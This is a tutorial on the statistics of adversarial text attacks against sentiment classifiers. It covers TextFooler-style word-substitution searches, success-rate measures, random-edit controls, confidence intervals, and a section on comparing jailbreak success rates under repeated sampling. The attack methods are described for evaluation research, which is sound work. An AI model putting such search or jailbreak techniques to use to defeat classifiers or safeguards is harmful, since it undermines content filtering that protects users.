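# Testing whether an adversarial text attack's effect is real: paired tests, confidence intervals and sample sizes on sentiment benchmarks

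## What an attack on a sentiment classifier measures, and where chance enters

A sentiment classifier labels a piece of text, typically a film or product review, as positive or negative. An adversarial text attack edits the text so that the classifier returns the wrong label while a human reader would still give the right one. Researchers run such attacks to find out how easily a hostile writer could get past a classifier, and to compare classifiers and defences. They usually report the outcome as a percentage from a few hundred to a thousand texts, and percentages from samples of that size vary by chance. Testing whether a percentage, or a gap between two of them, is bigger than chance would produce takes only a little statistics, but it requires knowing exactly what the percentage counts.

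Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) give a typical edit in *Is BERT Really Robust?* The original review reads, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Their attack, TextFooler, changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". The edited review makes the same complaint in slightly worse English, but the classifier gave the two versions opposite labels. TextFooler replaces whole words, while other attacks insert or swap single letters, which a spelling corrector can sometimes undo, or paraphrase entire sentences, which often changes the meaning. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) sort attacks into these three levels in *S-GBT* and note that word replacement has received particular attention in recent work.

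### Search attacks and fixed edits

TextFooler is a search attack, which means it tries edits on each text until the classifier errs or the options run out. It first ranks the words by influence, deleting each one in turn and recording how much the classifier's score for the correct label changes. Then it takes the most influential word, collects up to 50 near-synonyms, and discards those that are a different part of speech or that make the sentence too different from the original on an automatic similarity measure. It submits each remaining version to the classifier. If any version flips the label, the attack succeeds and stops. If none does, it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's score most and moves on to the next word.

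*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a widely used open-source library of attacks, describes text attacks in general as searches through possible edits under constraints such as grammar and similarity of meaning. These searches take many queries to the classifier. TextFooler averaged 1,134 queries per film review against BERT, a neural network trained first on large amounts of general text and then to label reviews. Many evaluations therefore set a query budget, a limit on how many times an attack may query the classifier for each text.

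A fixed edit, by contrast, is a change that the experimenter applies once to every text without consulting the classifier, such as a set pattern of typos. In a side experiment by Jin and colleagues, most of the damage came from trying versions of each text on the classifier under attack. They took film reviews that TextFooler had edited to defeat an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word, and gave them to BERT without further changes. BERT labelled 87.9% of them correctly. When TextFooler searched against BERT itself, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%. The two sets of reviews were not quite the same, but that can hardly explain a gap of this size.

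Some attacks fall in between. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) prepares its edits on substitute classifiers and never uses the target's outputs to improve them, but it counts a success if any one of several prepared versions works. Trying several versions of each text produces more failures even when the edits are arbitrary. An evaluator may therefore want a random-edit control, which makes random edits under the same limits and with the same number of tries as the attack.

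A fixed edit can raise accuracy as well as lower it, because it applies to every text and can accidentally turn a wrong label into a right one. A search attack normally runs only on texts that the classifier already labels correctly, and it stops at the first error, so it can lower accuracy but not raise it.

The film reviews in these experiments come from IMDB, the benchmark that most of the later examples use. In *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) collected 50,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half positive and half negative, and split them evenly into a training set and a test set with no film in both. They took at most 30 reviews of any film. They counted scores of 4 or less out of 10 as negative and 7 or more as positive, and left out reviews in between. Attacking all 25,000 test reviews at TextFooler's rate would take about 28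 million queries, so evaluators attack a sample instead. Jin and colleagues drew 1,000 reviews at random. How evaluators draw the sample affects how reliable the result is.

### One attack, count by count

The TextAttack documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives a small example. It uses DeepWordBug, a search attack that misspells influential words, against an LSTM that classifies Rotten Tomatoes film reviews averaging about 19 words.

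The run starts with 200 texts. The LSTM labels 43 of them wrongly before any edit, so the attack skips those. The other 157, which the LSTM labels correctly before any edit, are the attacked texts. The attack finds a misspelling that makes the LSTM wrong on 128 of them and fails on the remaining 29. These counts give four measures.

| Measure | What it divides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | texts correct before any edit, by all sampled texts | 157/200 = 78.5% |
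| Attack success rate (ASR) | texts broken, by attacked texts | 128/157 = 81.5% |
| Accuracy under attack | texts correct before and after the attack, by all sampled texts | 29/200 = 14.5% |
| Accuracy drop | clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack | 78.5 − 14.5 = 64 points |

The accuracy drop is in percentage points because it is one percentage minus another. Here it is 128/200, or 64 percentage points. The ASR has the same numerator, the 128 broken texts, but its denominator is the 157 attacked texts rather than all 200 sampled texts. Multiplying the ASR by the clean accuracy therefore gives the drop (0.815 × 0.785 = 0.64). This holds only if the attack leaves the initially wrong texts alone.

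Accuracy drop and attack success rate (ASR) can rank results in opposite orders. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) reports a best case in which its attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, a drop of 71.0 points. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6%, a larger drop of 77.3 points. But dividing each drop by the clean accuracy gives an ASR of 92.4% for Singh and colleagues and 85.0% for TextFooler. The classifiers and test conditions differ, so neither measure settles which attack is better. One paper's ASR also isn't directly comparable with another paper's drop, because ASR is a fraction of the examples the classifier originally got right, while the drop is a fraction of all examples. A classifier with low clean accuracy will always show a small drop, because the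 drop can't exceed the clean accuracy.

With 200 texts, each text accounts for half a percentage point of accuracy. If the attack had failed on four of the 128 texts it broke, the drop in accuracy would be 62 points instead of 64, and the attack success rate (ASR) would be 79.0% instead of 81.5%.

### Where chance enters

Several things could have shifted those four texts.

- The 200 texts are one draw from a larger pool, and another draw would hold a different mix of easy and hard ones.
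- The attack may itself make random choices: the one by Singh and colleagues picks the words to replace at random, so a second run on the same review can fail where the first succeeded.
- Some classifiers, for instance a chat model that someone has asked for a label, can label the same text differently on two occasions.
- Training normally involves random starting values and a random order of examples, so the same design trained twice on the same data gives two somewhat different classifiers.
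- Someone has to judge whether each edited review still deserves its original label, positive or negative, which is inherently a human decision, as Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, argue, and two careful judges can disagree.

The size of each source of chance varies a great deal between evaluations, and the same data may not reveal them all. The counts 128 and 157 give some information about the luck of the draw, because the texts differ from one another and the spread among them is visible. Measuring the luck of training requires training the classifier again, since all 200 texts were tested on the same trained classifier. Morris and colleagues repeated the training for one of their results, on the effect of adding edited texts to the training data, and plotted it with 95% intervals over five runs.

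### The statistical terms

Half of IMDB's reviews are positive and half are negative, so a coin toss would label 50% of them correctly. Suppose a classifier labels 15 of 20 randomly drawn reviews correctly, and we want to know whether it is better than a coin toss.

The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, usually that there is no effect or no difference. Here, it is that the classifier's true accuracy is 50%. In an attack evaluation, it might be that two attacks have the same true success rate.

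The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from what the null hypothesis predicts as the observed result, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation were true. Guessing by flipping a fair coin gives 15 or more right answers out of 20 about 2.1% of the time, and 5 or fewer equally often. Counting both directions, the usual default, gives p = 0.041. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less, a cut-off they are supposed to fix before seeing the data.

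A confidence interval is a range computed so that, over repeated samples, it contains the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%. For a classifier that gets 15 out of 20 right, one standard method gives roughly 51% to 91%. This interval just excludes 50%, in agreement with the p-value, but it also shows that the classifier could be anywhere from barely better than a coin to very good. The 95% applies to the method, and any particular interval either contains the true value or does not, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, which lists 25 common misreadings.

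Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. If the classifier's true accuracy were 75%, a sample of 20 reviews would produce a significant result only 62% of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80% power. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a given sample would detect with that power. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two studies each have 80% power to detect a real effect, both will reach significance at most 64% of the time, and in about one case in three only one will. Sampling variation alone can therefore make two papers on the same attack appear to contradict each other.

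The p-value is the term people most often read too much into. The calculation in the toy case assumed that the classifier was guessing, so 0.041 is not the probability that it was. A p-value also doesn't measure the size of an effect. A classifier that got 51% of all 25,000 IMDB test reviews right would be nearly useless, but its p-value against guessing would be about 0.002, far smaller than the 0.041 for 15 out of 20. A large p-value doesn't show that there is no effect. Getting 14 out of 20 right gives p = 0.12, but the best single estimate of the accuracy is still 70%.

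A small p-value also doesn't identify which assumption was wrong. The null hypothesis may be false, the reviews may not have been a random draw, or someone may have run the attack with five settings and published only the best result.

Experienced researchers make these mistakes too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to professional statisticians. In one study, 80% of methodology instructors accepted at least one of six false statements about a significant result. In another, about 2% of 562 students and researchers recognised that all six statements about a confidence interval were false, and experience made no meaningful difference.

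Two conditions are paired when the evaluator applies both to the same texts, so that each text has two outcomes. Hard reviews are then hard for both conditions, which makes the difference between the conditions easier to detect than with two separate samples. A text on which the two outcomes differ is called a discordant pair. McNemar's test, which is for paired yes/no outcomes, uses only the discordant pairs. Its null hypothesis is that they are equally likely to differ in either direction. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) uses the test in the usual way, to compare two classifiers on the same test items.

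The TextAttack example is also paired, since each of the 200 texts has one outcome before the attack and one after it. The outcome is the same both times for the 43 texts the classifier initially got wrong and the 29 on which the attack failed. The other 128 pairs are discordant, and all of them go from right to wrong. The attack skipped the texts that the classifier already got wrong, so no pair could have gone from wrong to right. McNemar's test on these counts would therefore reject an even split between the two directions, which was impossible from the outset.

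## Choosing what the attack is compared with

The outcome of McNemar's test was known in advance in the TextAttack example, as it is for every search attack, because predictions can go from right to wrong but never back. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) skips initially wrong cases for this reason when attacking language models that return a decision instead of text. Whether the drop in accuracy is significant is therefore usually the wrong question to ask about a search attack.

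If the classifier is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same text the same label, one flipped label refutes the claim that the attack never works, and no p-value is needed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that people often attack AI systems to get this sort of "existence proof", without trying to measure anything. A classifier that is not deterministic also needs to be rerun on the unchanged texts, because its labels can change by chance. Hu and colleagues sent their unchanged questions to the model again and got 4 wrong answers in 2,388 calls, or 0.17%. Noise at that rate could explain a single flip, but not the 46.3% of correct decisions that their attacks flipped.

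One-way flips also produce small p-values from only a few changed texts. Suppose an attack runs on 900 reviews and breaks six of them, an ASR of 0.7%. Six flips in one direction and none in the other give p = 0.03 on McNemar's test. The p-value would be the same if the attack had broken six reviews out of 9,000, because the test ignores texts that didn't flip. A researcher could report either result as a statistically significant drop in accuracy, although the attack is close to useless in both.

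### Fixed edits, where flips go both ways

The plain before-and-after question makes sense for a fixed edit, which can correct the classifier's mistakes as well as cause new ones. Suppose a set pattern of typos is added to 1,000 reviews, of which the classifier had labelled 900 correctly. It now gets 40 of those 900 wrong but 25 of the other 100 right, so accuracy falls from 90.0% to 88.5%. Under the null hypothesis that the typos do no net harm, each of the 65 changed labels is equally likely to have become right or wrong. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 25 would then occur about 8% of the time, so this sample is not enough to establish whether the typos lower accuracy.

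Reporting the effect of a fixed edit as an ASR leaves out the repairs. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) applies such a formula to simple character changes, counting only the texts that the model labelled correctly before the edit. In the example above, the formula would give 40/900, or 4.4%. A pattern of typos that broke 30 reviews and repaired 30 would leave accuracy unchanged but still have an ASR of 3.3%. Some reviews are so close to the line between positive and negative that almost any change flips the model's prediction, and the ASR includes only the flips from correct to incorrect. The accuracy drop over all sampled texts is a better measure for a fixed edit.

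### Questions worth testing

A question about a search attack is useful only if its null hypothesis could be true, as is the case for the four questions in the table. "Share" there means the true share in the whole pool of texts that the sample came from.

| Question | Null hypothesis | What the evaluator must keep the same or fix |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attack beat random editing? | The attack and a random-edit control break the same share of texts | Texts, classifier, limits on edits, number of tries |
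| Does the attack beat another attack? | The two attacks break the same share of texts | Texts, classifier, limits on edits, query budget |
| Does the attack break more than a stated share of texts? | It breaks the stated share or less | The stated share, before the run |
| Does a defence help? | The attack breaks the same share of texts with the defence as without it | Texts, limits on edits, query budget |

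Comparing the attack with a stated share suits someone who must decide whether a classifier is good enough to use. Suppose an attack breaks 540 of 900 attacked reviews, or 60%. The p-value is a few in a billion against a stated share of 50% but about 0.2 against 58%, so a true rate of 58% remains quite possible. The evaluator has to choose the share in advance, since a low enough share will always give a small p-value.

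Comparisons between attacks are often decided by small margins. In one set of results in *PivotAttack* (2026), the new attack breaks 51.5% of short film reviews, compared with 48.8% for LimeAttack and 48.6% for TextHacker. PivotAttack also changes slightly more of the words in these reviews than LimeAttack does (6.0% against 5.1%). On Yelp business reviews, it ties with TextHacker at 12.9% but changes about half as many words. Either luck or a slight difference in the rules could by itself explain a gap of two or three points.

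To test a defence, the evaluator has to run the attack afresh against the defended classifier. Edits prepared against the undefended classifier will mostly fail whether or not the defence works, as TextFooler's edits did when Jin and colleagues passed them from an LSTM to BERT. The size of the attack also matters, because a weak attack can make a modest defence look strong. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests a defence for a retriever, a model that scores documents by how well they match a query. The defence seemed to cut the attack's success rate much more when the attack was small than when it could try 16 times as many versions of each text.

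### Building a random-edit control

Even a paper with one attack and one classifier can include a random-edit control. A fair one works like this:

1. Take the same attacked texts as the attack.
2. For each text, pick words at random, up to the attack's word limit, and replace each with a random choice from the attack's own list of candidate replacements.
3. Discard any version that fails the attack's similarity filter.
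4. Submit the version to the classifier. If the label is wrong, count the text as broken and stop. If the label is right, throw the version away and start again from the original text, until the control has used up the attack's query budget.

The control stays random because it discards failed versions. If it kept the edits that lowered the classifier's confidence and built on them, it would be a crude search attack. Its query budget for each text should be the maximum the attack is allowed, not the number the attack actually used. A search attack stops as soon as it succeeds, so matching the number used would give the control very few tries on the easiest texts.

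Suppose the attack breaks 540 of 900 attacked reviews and the control breaks 120. The success rates are 60.0% and 13.3%, so the attack's advantage over random editing is 46.7 percentage points. A before-and-after test would not reveal this advantage. The control's 120 flips, all from correct to incorrect, give a p-value below 10⁻³⁵, so by that test random editing also causes a statistically significant drop in accuracy.

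The evaluator should save the outcome for every review and not just the totals, because the totals don't show how many reviews both methods broke. If the attack's 540 broken reviews include all 120 of the control's, the attack alone broke 420 and the control alone broke none. If there was no overlap, the counts are 540 and 120. Both splits are far too lopsided to be chance. But if the control had broken 510 reviews, the strength of the evidence would depend heavily on the overlap. With the greatest possible overlap, the counts would be 30 and 0, and the p-value about two in a billion. With the smallest, they would be 390 and 360, and the p-value about 0.27.

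### Controls in published work

Some text-attack papers report a similar control. *TextBugger* (2018), which attacks mainly with misspellings, includes a control that changes a random 10% of the words, apparently once per text. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, replaced random words with random synonyms in 2,000 IMDB reviews, changing at most 20% of the words. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, visited the words of short film reviews in random order and tried one random near-synonym at each position. They also ran a version that repeated these passes until the label flipped or it reached a limit.

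| Test | Broken by the control | Broken by search attacks |
|---|---|---|
| *TextBugger*: LSTM, IMDB | 0.8% | 86.7% |
| Mozes and colleagues: RoBERTa, IMDB | about 7% | about 56% |
| Berger and colleagues: BERT, strict similarity filter, one pass | 11.5% | 17–22% |
| The same, repeated passes | 17.3% | 17–22% |
| BERT, no filter, one pass | 68.3% | 98–100% |
| The same, repeated passes | 98.7% | 98–100% |

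The control's rate ranges from under 1% to nearly 99%, so an evaluator cannot reuse a rate from another paper. The rate depends heavily on the classifier. The figures for Mozes and colleagues are the fall in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy for RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. Random synonyms lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB by about 6 points, but the same kind of editing lowered an older convolutional network's accuracy by 13 points and an LSTM's by 18.

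Mozes and colleagues also ran an intermediate attack, which picked words at random, as the control did, but replaced each with the synonym that most changed the classifier's confidence in the correct label. RoBERTa's accuracy was 87.3% after fully random edits, 41.5% after this attack, and 41.0% after PWWS, a published attack that also ranks words by importance. The choice of synonyms therefore accounted for almost all of the difference between random edits and PWWS. Ranking the words may still have been worthwhile, since PWWS changed few words despite having no limit on how many it could change.

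Berger and colleagues found less benefit from search. Under the strict filter, the repeated random version broke 17.3% of reviews, while the word ranking that TextFooler uses broke 17.0% and needed twice as many queries. They attribute this to the average word in their vocabulary having fewer than one permitted replacement, which left a search little to choose from. However, both of their random versions kept a replacement only if it moved the classifier towards a mistake, and the repeated version could change the same word more than once, which the attacks could not. A control that started afresh after each failed attempt would probably have scored lower. The comparison is still fairly good evidence that elaborate searches gained little over a crude one.

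The number of tries an attack gets per review can greatly change its measured effect. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) made at least 100 misspelled versions of each of 1,000 short film reviews at every level of editing. RoBERTa labelled 95.3% of the unedited reviews correctly. At the lightest level, with typos placed at random, it labelled 90.1% of versions correctly on average, but it labelled every version correctly for only 35.5% of the reviews. The same random typos therefore lowered accuracy by about 5 points with one try per review and about 60 points with a hundred or more.

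Chen and colleagues then aimed the typos at the most influential words. Average accuracy was much lower, at 71.7%, yet 66.3% of reviews were classified correctly in every version, nearly twice as many as with random typos. They suggest that the guided attack kept changing the same few words, which left it fewer different versions to try. *TextBugger* concludes from its control that an attack must pick the important words to succeed. That may be true for a single try, but the results from Chen and colleagues make it doubtful when an attack has a hundred tries.

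A control can also isolate the effect of the search. Hu and colleagues compared the first edit a language model proposed with the best edit from a full search, on the same 465 pairs of question and attack method. The first edit flipped 13.1% of decisions and the full search flipped 43.2%. Because the language model wrote even the first edit to mislead the classifier, the 30-point gap measures the effect of searching but not the effect of editing in general.

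### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues ask when attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. They write about jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chat model comply with a harmful request, but most of their argument also applies to other attacks. They begin with a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. Calling the new treatment better is a claim about patients in general, and the two percentages only estimate how those patients would fare. If one percentage measured survival after two years and the other after three, the comparison would not be fair, however many patients took part.

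They set out two conditions that are together sufficient for a fair comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the quantities being estimated. The second, measurement validity, is that each success rate accurately measures its quantity. Significance tests and confidence intervals account only for chance variation from sampling, so a larger sample cannot make up for failing either condition.

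Their main example is a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method drew 392 responses to each harmful prompt, sampling eight times under each of 49 settings of the model, and had a second model pick the most promising response. The second method spent 500 steps refining a prompt and then drew a single response. If a prompt has a 1% chance of working on each try, the chance that it works at least once in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Because the two scores measure different things, the gap between them doesn't show that the first method is more effective.

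Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 100 prompts, drawing 49 responses under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost every setting, but the share of prompts for which at least one of the 49 responses succeeded rose as the settings made the model's output more random. Suppose half the prompts work 40% of the time and the other half never work. A single try then succeeds 20% of the time, and 49 tries succeed on about half the prompts. If every prompt instead works 20% of the time, the single-try rate is the same, but 49 tries succeed on practically all of them. More random output spread small chances of success across more prompts, so more prompts succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

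Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 harmful prompts to one of the more cautious models, 50 times each and without any jailbreak. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different automatic judges of success, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but most of the 17 methods scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend repeated sampling as a baseline for any jailbreak that gets many tries. This baseline serves the same purpose as a random-edit control for text attacks.

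Measurements can be invalid even when the quantities being compared match. Suppose an attack truly succeeds half the time against each of two models, and a judge labels 80% of the outcomes correctly for both. If the judge's errors are mostly failures labelled as successes on one model and successes labelled as failures on the other, the measured success rates can be 60% and 46%.

### Applying the conditions to sentiment attacks

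The success rates of two attacks on a sentiment classifier are comparable only if both attacks have the same query budget. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) ran several search methods under a range of budgets in *Searching for a Search Method*. On film and Yelp reviews, methods that rank the words first did best with few queries, but slower methods that reconsider every word at each step overtook them as the budget grew. The evaluator's choice of budget could therefore determine which kind of method did better.

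The limits on edits matter at least as much as the search method. Yoo and colleagues ran the same search against BERT on Yelp reviews with three different sets of permitted replacements and similarity filters, and it succeeded on 42.7%, 67.3% and 95.6% of the texts. Within any one set, the best and worst search methods were at most 24 points apart. On IMDB, Mozes and colleagues found that PWWS did more damage than a genetic attack, but their 20% word limit applied only to the genetic attack. On a set of shorter reviews, the genetic attack did poorly under its usual limit on how far replacements could be from the original words. They loosened that limit, and it then beat PWWS easily. Because the reviews and the rules both changed, the reversal is weak evidence about which search is better.

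A comparison is unfair if one attack succeeds when any of its K candidates works and the other gets only one try. The same problem arises with jailbreaks. SEP-Attack gets several prepared versions of each text, so an evaluator comparing it with a method that prepares one must either let that method prepare as many or score SEP-Attack on a single version chosen in advance.

Papers also define success in two ways. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, gives a general formula in which an attack succeeds when the classifier's prediction changes, but in his experiments it succeeds when the prediction differs from the true label. The definitions agree for texts that the classifier got right at first, but they can differ if the evaluator also attacks the texts it got wrong. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly, and the attack changes the prediction on 540 of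 those and on 80 of the other 100, the success rate by changed predictions is 620/1,000, or 62%. With only two labels, however, the 80 changes corrected the classifier's mistakes.

Checking the classifier's answer against the true label needs no judge. The similarity filter is less reliable because it is usually another language model. Morris points out that when the filter passes an edit that changed the meaning, the evaluator records the filter's error as the classifier's. An attack with a laxer filter can therefore have a higher success rate without being better at fooling the classifier.

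Jin and colleagues' published comparison for TextFooler has several of these problems. It lists success rates against an LSTM on IMDB of 99.7% for TextFooler, 97.0% for an older genetic attack and 86.7% for TextBugger. Yoo and colleagues object that TextFooler and the genetic attack used different filters. The TextBugger figures, including the share of words changed, match the TextBugger paper's results to the decimal, which suggests that Jin and colleagues copied them instead of rerunning the attack. If so, they come from a different LSTM, and from an attack that used misspellings and had access to the classifier's internals. With a few hundred reviews per attack, the 13-point gap between TextFooler and TextBugger would be highly significant, but the p-value would not show which of these differences caused it.

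## Putting a confidence interval on one success rate or one accuracy drop

Even in a fair comparison, the percentages would differ with another sample of texts. In the TextAttack example, the attack broke 128 of 157 attacked texts, an attack success rate (ASR) of 81.5%. The true ASR is the share it would break across the whole pool of texts that the classifier labels correctly. Three common confidence intervals for such a share are the Wald, Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals.

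All three formulas treat the attacked texts as independent random draws from the pool, and the attack either succeeds or fails on each one. The texts need not be equally hard to attack. Reviews of the same film are not quite independent, though, so they need a wider interval than any of these formulas gives.

### The three formulas

Write k for the number of broken texts, n for the number attacked, and p̂ for the observed share k/n. The Wald interval, the one in most textbooks, is

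p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's share and the true share. The formula uses 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution, or bell curve, lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The result is approximate because the formula treats sample shares as normally distributed and calculates the standard error from the observed share instead of the unknown true one.

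The Wilson interval keeps the first approximation and drops the second. It takes each candidate value p for the true share, works out the standard error that p itself implies, √(p(1 − p)/n), and keeps p if the observed share lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the values that just qualify gives

(k + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) ± 1.96/(n + 3.84) × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)

Clopper-Pearson makes neither approximation. Its lower limit is the value of p at which k or more broken texts would have a probability of exactly 2.5%:

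Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summed from i = k to i = n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i texts out of n. The upper limit is the true rate at which a count of k or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%. These equations usually have no closed-form solution, but Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives the standard way to calculate the limits from the beta distribution. In a spreadsheet, they are BETA.INV(0.025, k, n − k + 1) and BETA.INV(0.975, k + 1, n − k).

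For 128 of 157, the Wald standard error is √(0.8153 × 0.1847/157) = 0.0310. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.1 points on either side of 81.5%. The Wilson interval is centred at 129.92/160.84, or 80.8%, and its margin is 1.96/160.84 × √(128 × 29/157 + 0.96) = 0.0604, or 6.0 points.

| Interval for 128 of 157 | Lower limit | Upper limit | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 75.5% | 87.6% | 12.1 points |
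| Wilson | 74.7% | 86.8% | 12.1 points |
| Clopper-Pearson | 74.6% | 87.3% | 12.7 points |

The Wald interval excludes a true ASR of 75%, but the Wilson interval includes it. The observed ASR of 81.5% is 6.5 points above 75%. That difference is 2.1 standard errors for the Wald interval, which uses the standard error at 81.5% (3.1 points), and 1.9 for the Wilson interval, which uses the standard error at 75% (3.5 points). The standard error at 75% is the right one for judging whether a true ASR of 75% could have produced the observed result.

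The choice of interval hardly matters in this example, since the methods' limits differ by at most one percentage point. Clopper-Pearson is slightly wider than the others. Thulin shows that it is wider than the Wilson interval by about 1/n on average, almost regardless of the true share. Here n is 157, so 1/n is 0.6 percentage points, which matches the table.

### The accuracy drop

In a search attack, no label can go from wrong to right, so the accuracy drop is the share of all sampled texts whose label goes from right to wrong, 128 of 200 in this example. The same formulas therefore apply with n = 200, although a difference between two percentages usually needs its own methods. The Wilson interval around the 64-point drop runs from 57.1 to 70.3 points.

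Two shortcuts give the wrong interval for the accuracy drop. Multiplying the limits for the ASR by the clean accuracy of 78.5% gives 58.7 to 68.2 points, which is too narrow because it omits the uncertainty in the clean accuracy, also estimated from 200 texts. Treating clean accuracy and accuracy under attack as results from two separate samples and combining their standard errors gives 56.5 to 71.5 points, which is too wide because the same texts produced both figures.

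A fixed edit can correct some wrong predictions as well as cause new errors, so the accuracy drop it produces is a difference between two paired proportions. That difference needs a confidence interval designed for paired data, which is covered with the paired tests.

### Why Wald fails near 0% and 100%

Many attack results are close to 0% or 100%. Strong attacks on weak classifiers reach 99% or more, and random-edit controls can score under 1%. The Wald interval is least accurate near these extremes because its estimated standard error shrinks to zero as the observed rate approaches either one.

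If an attack breaks all 157 texts, the Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the success rate is known exactly. If it breaks 156, the interval runs from 98.1% to 100.6%, although a success rate can't exceed 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the condition for such overshoots. With 157 texts, they occur when one, two or three texts are left unbroken.

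A 95% Wald interval can have coverage well below 95%, where coverage is the share of repeated samples whose interval contains the true value. If the true ASR is 99%, an attack on 157 texts will succeed on all of them about 21% of the time. The Wald interval is then 100% to 100%, which misses the true value, so its coverage is only about 79%. The Wilson interval has coverage of about 98% under the same conditions.

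The Wald interval's coverage does not improve steadily as the sample grows. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that for a true share of 0.5%, the coverage of the 95% Wald interval climbs to 94.5% at a sample size of 591 and then falls to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one success, which occur about 15% of the time. For these samples, the upper end of the interval is just above 0.5% with 591 observations but just below it with 592, so the interval no longer contains the true share.

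Textbooks often allow the Wald interval when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues show that neither rule guarantees the interval's nominal coverage. Even in very large samples, coverage can be as low as 87.5% under the rule of 5 and 92.6% under the rule of 10. Coverage can fall short even when the true share is 50%, where it is 91.9% for a sample of 40.

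### How the alternatives compare

A simple way to repair the Wald interval is to add two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the data before applying the same formula. This gives the Agresti-Coull interval. For the TextAttack example, the adjusted count is 130 of 161, and the limits are 74.7% and 86.8%, the same as Wilson's to one decimal place.

Kahouadji (2025), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*, tested the three methods by simulation. He created populations of 10,000 items with true shares from 1% to 99%, in steps of one point. From each population he drew random samples of every size from 1 to 100, computed the intervals, and checked whether they contained the true share, repeating this 1,000 times for each combination of size and share. He then extended the comparison to sizes up to 1,000. He scored each method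 by the percentage of combinations in which its coverage reached the stated confidence level. The results for 95% intervals follow.

| Interval | Sizes 1 to 100 | Sizes 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 13.9% | 62.3% |
| Wilson | 60.9% | 79.7% |
| Adjusted Wilson, 4 added | 74.8% | 84.1% |

Kahouadji also varied the number of imaginary observations from 1 to 8. Four worked best for 95% intervals, three for 90% and six for 99%.

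The case against Wald is strong, but the ranking of the other two depends on the score. Coverage of 94.9% counts as a failure and 99.9% as a success, so wider intervals score better, however excessive their width. Clopper-Pearson, which he left out, would probably have scored higher than all three. With only 1,000 repetitions, an interval whose true coverage was exactly 95% would also fall short by chance nearly half the time. A sample of 1,000 from a population of only 10,000 varies about 5% less than the formulas assume, which makes every method's coverage look better at the larger sample sizes.

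Bowyer and colleagues judged intervals by how far their coverage was above or below the stated level. They drew true accuracies uniformly between 0% and 100% and simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Wilson's coverage stayed close to the stated level even in the smaller tests, and they recommend it over Clopper-Pearson, which they find too wide. In Python, SciPy's `binomtest(128, 157).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` gives the Wilson limits, and replacing "wilson" with "exact" gives Clopper-Pearson.

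Statisticians disagree about the Clopper-Pearson interval because some want coverage of at least 95%, while others accept coverage close to 95%. Clopper-Pearson coverage never falls below 95% for any true share, provided the draws are independent. Brown and colleagues call the interval "wastefully conservative" and would accept coverage that is sometimes slightly above or below 95%. They recommend the Wilson interval for samples up to 40 and, for its simplicity, adjusted Wilson above that. Thulin answers that the shortfall can persist in large samples. Over true shares from 1% to 99%, the Wilson interval's lowest coverage is about 93% with 250 observations and still no better than 94% with 2,000. He adds that these low points usually lie near 0% and 100%, so they matter only to people whose results are also near those extremes, as attack evaluators' results often are.

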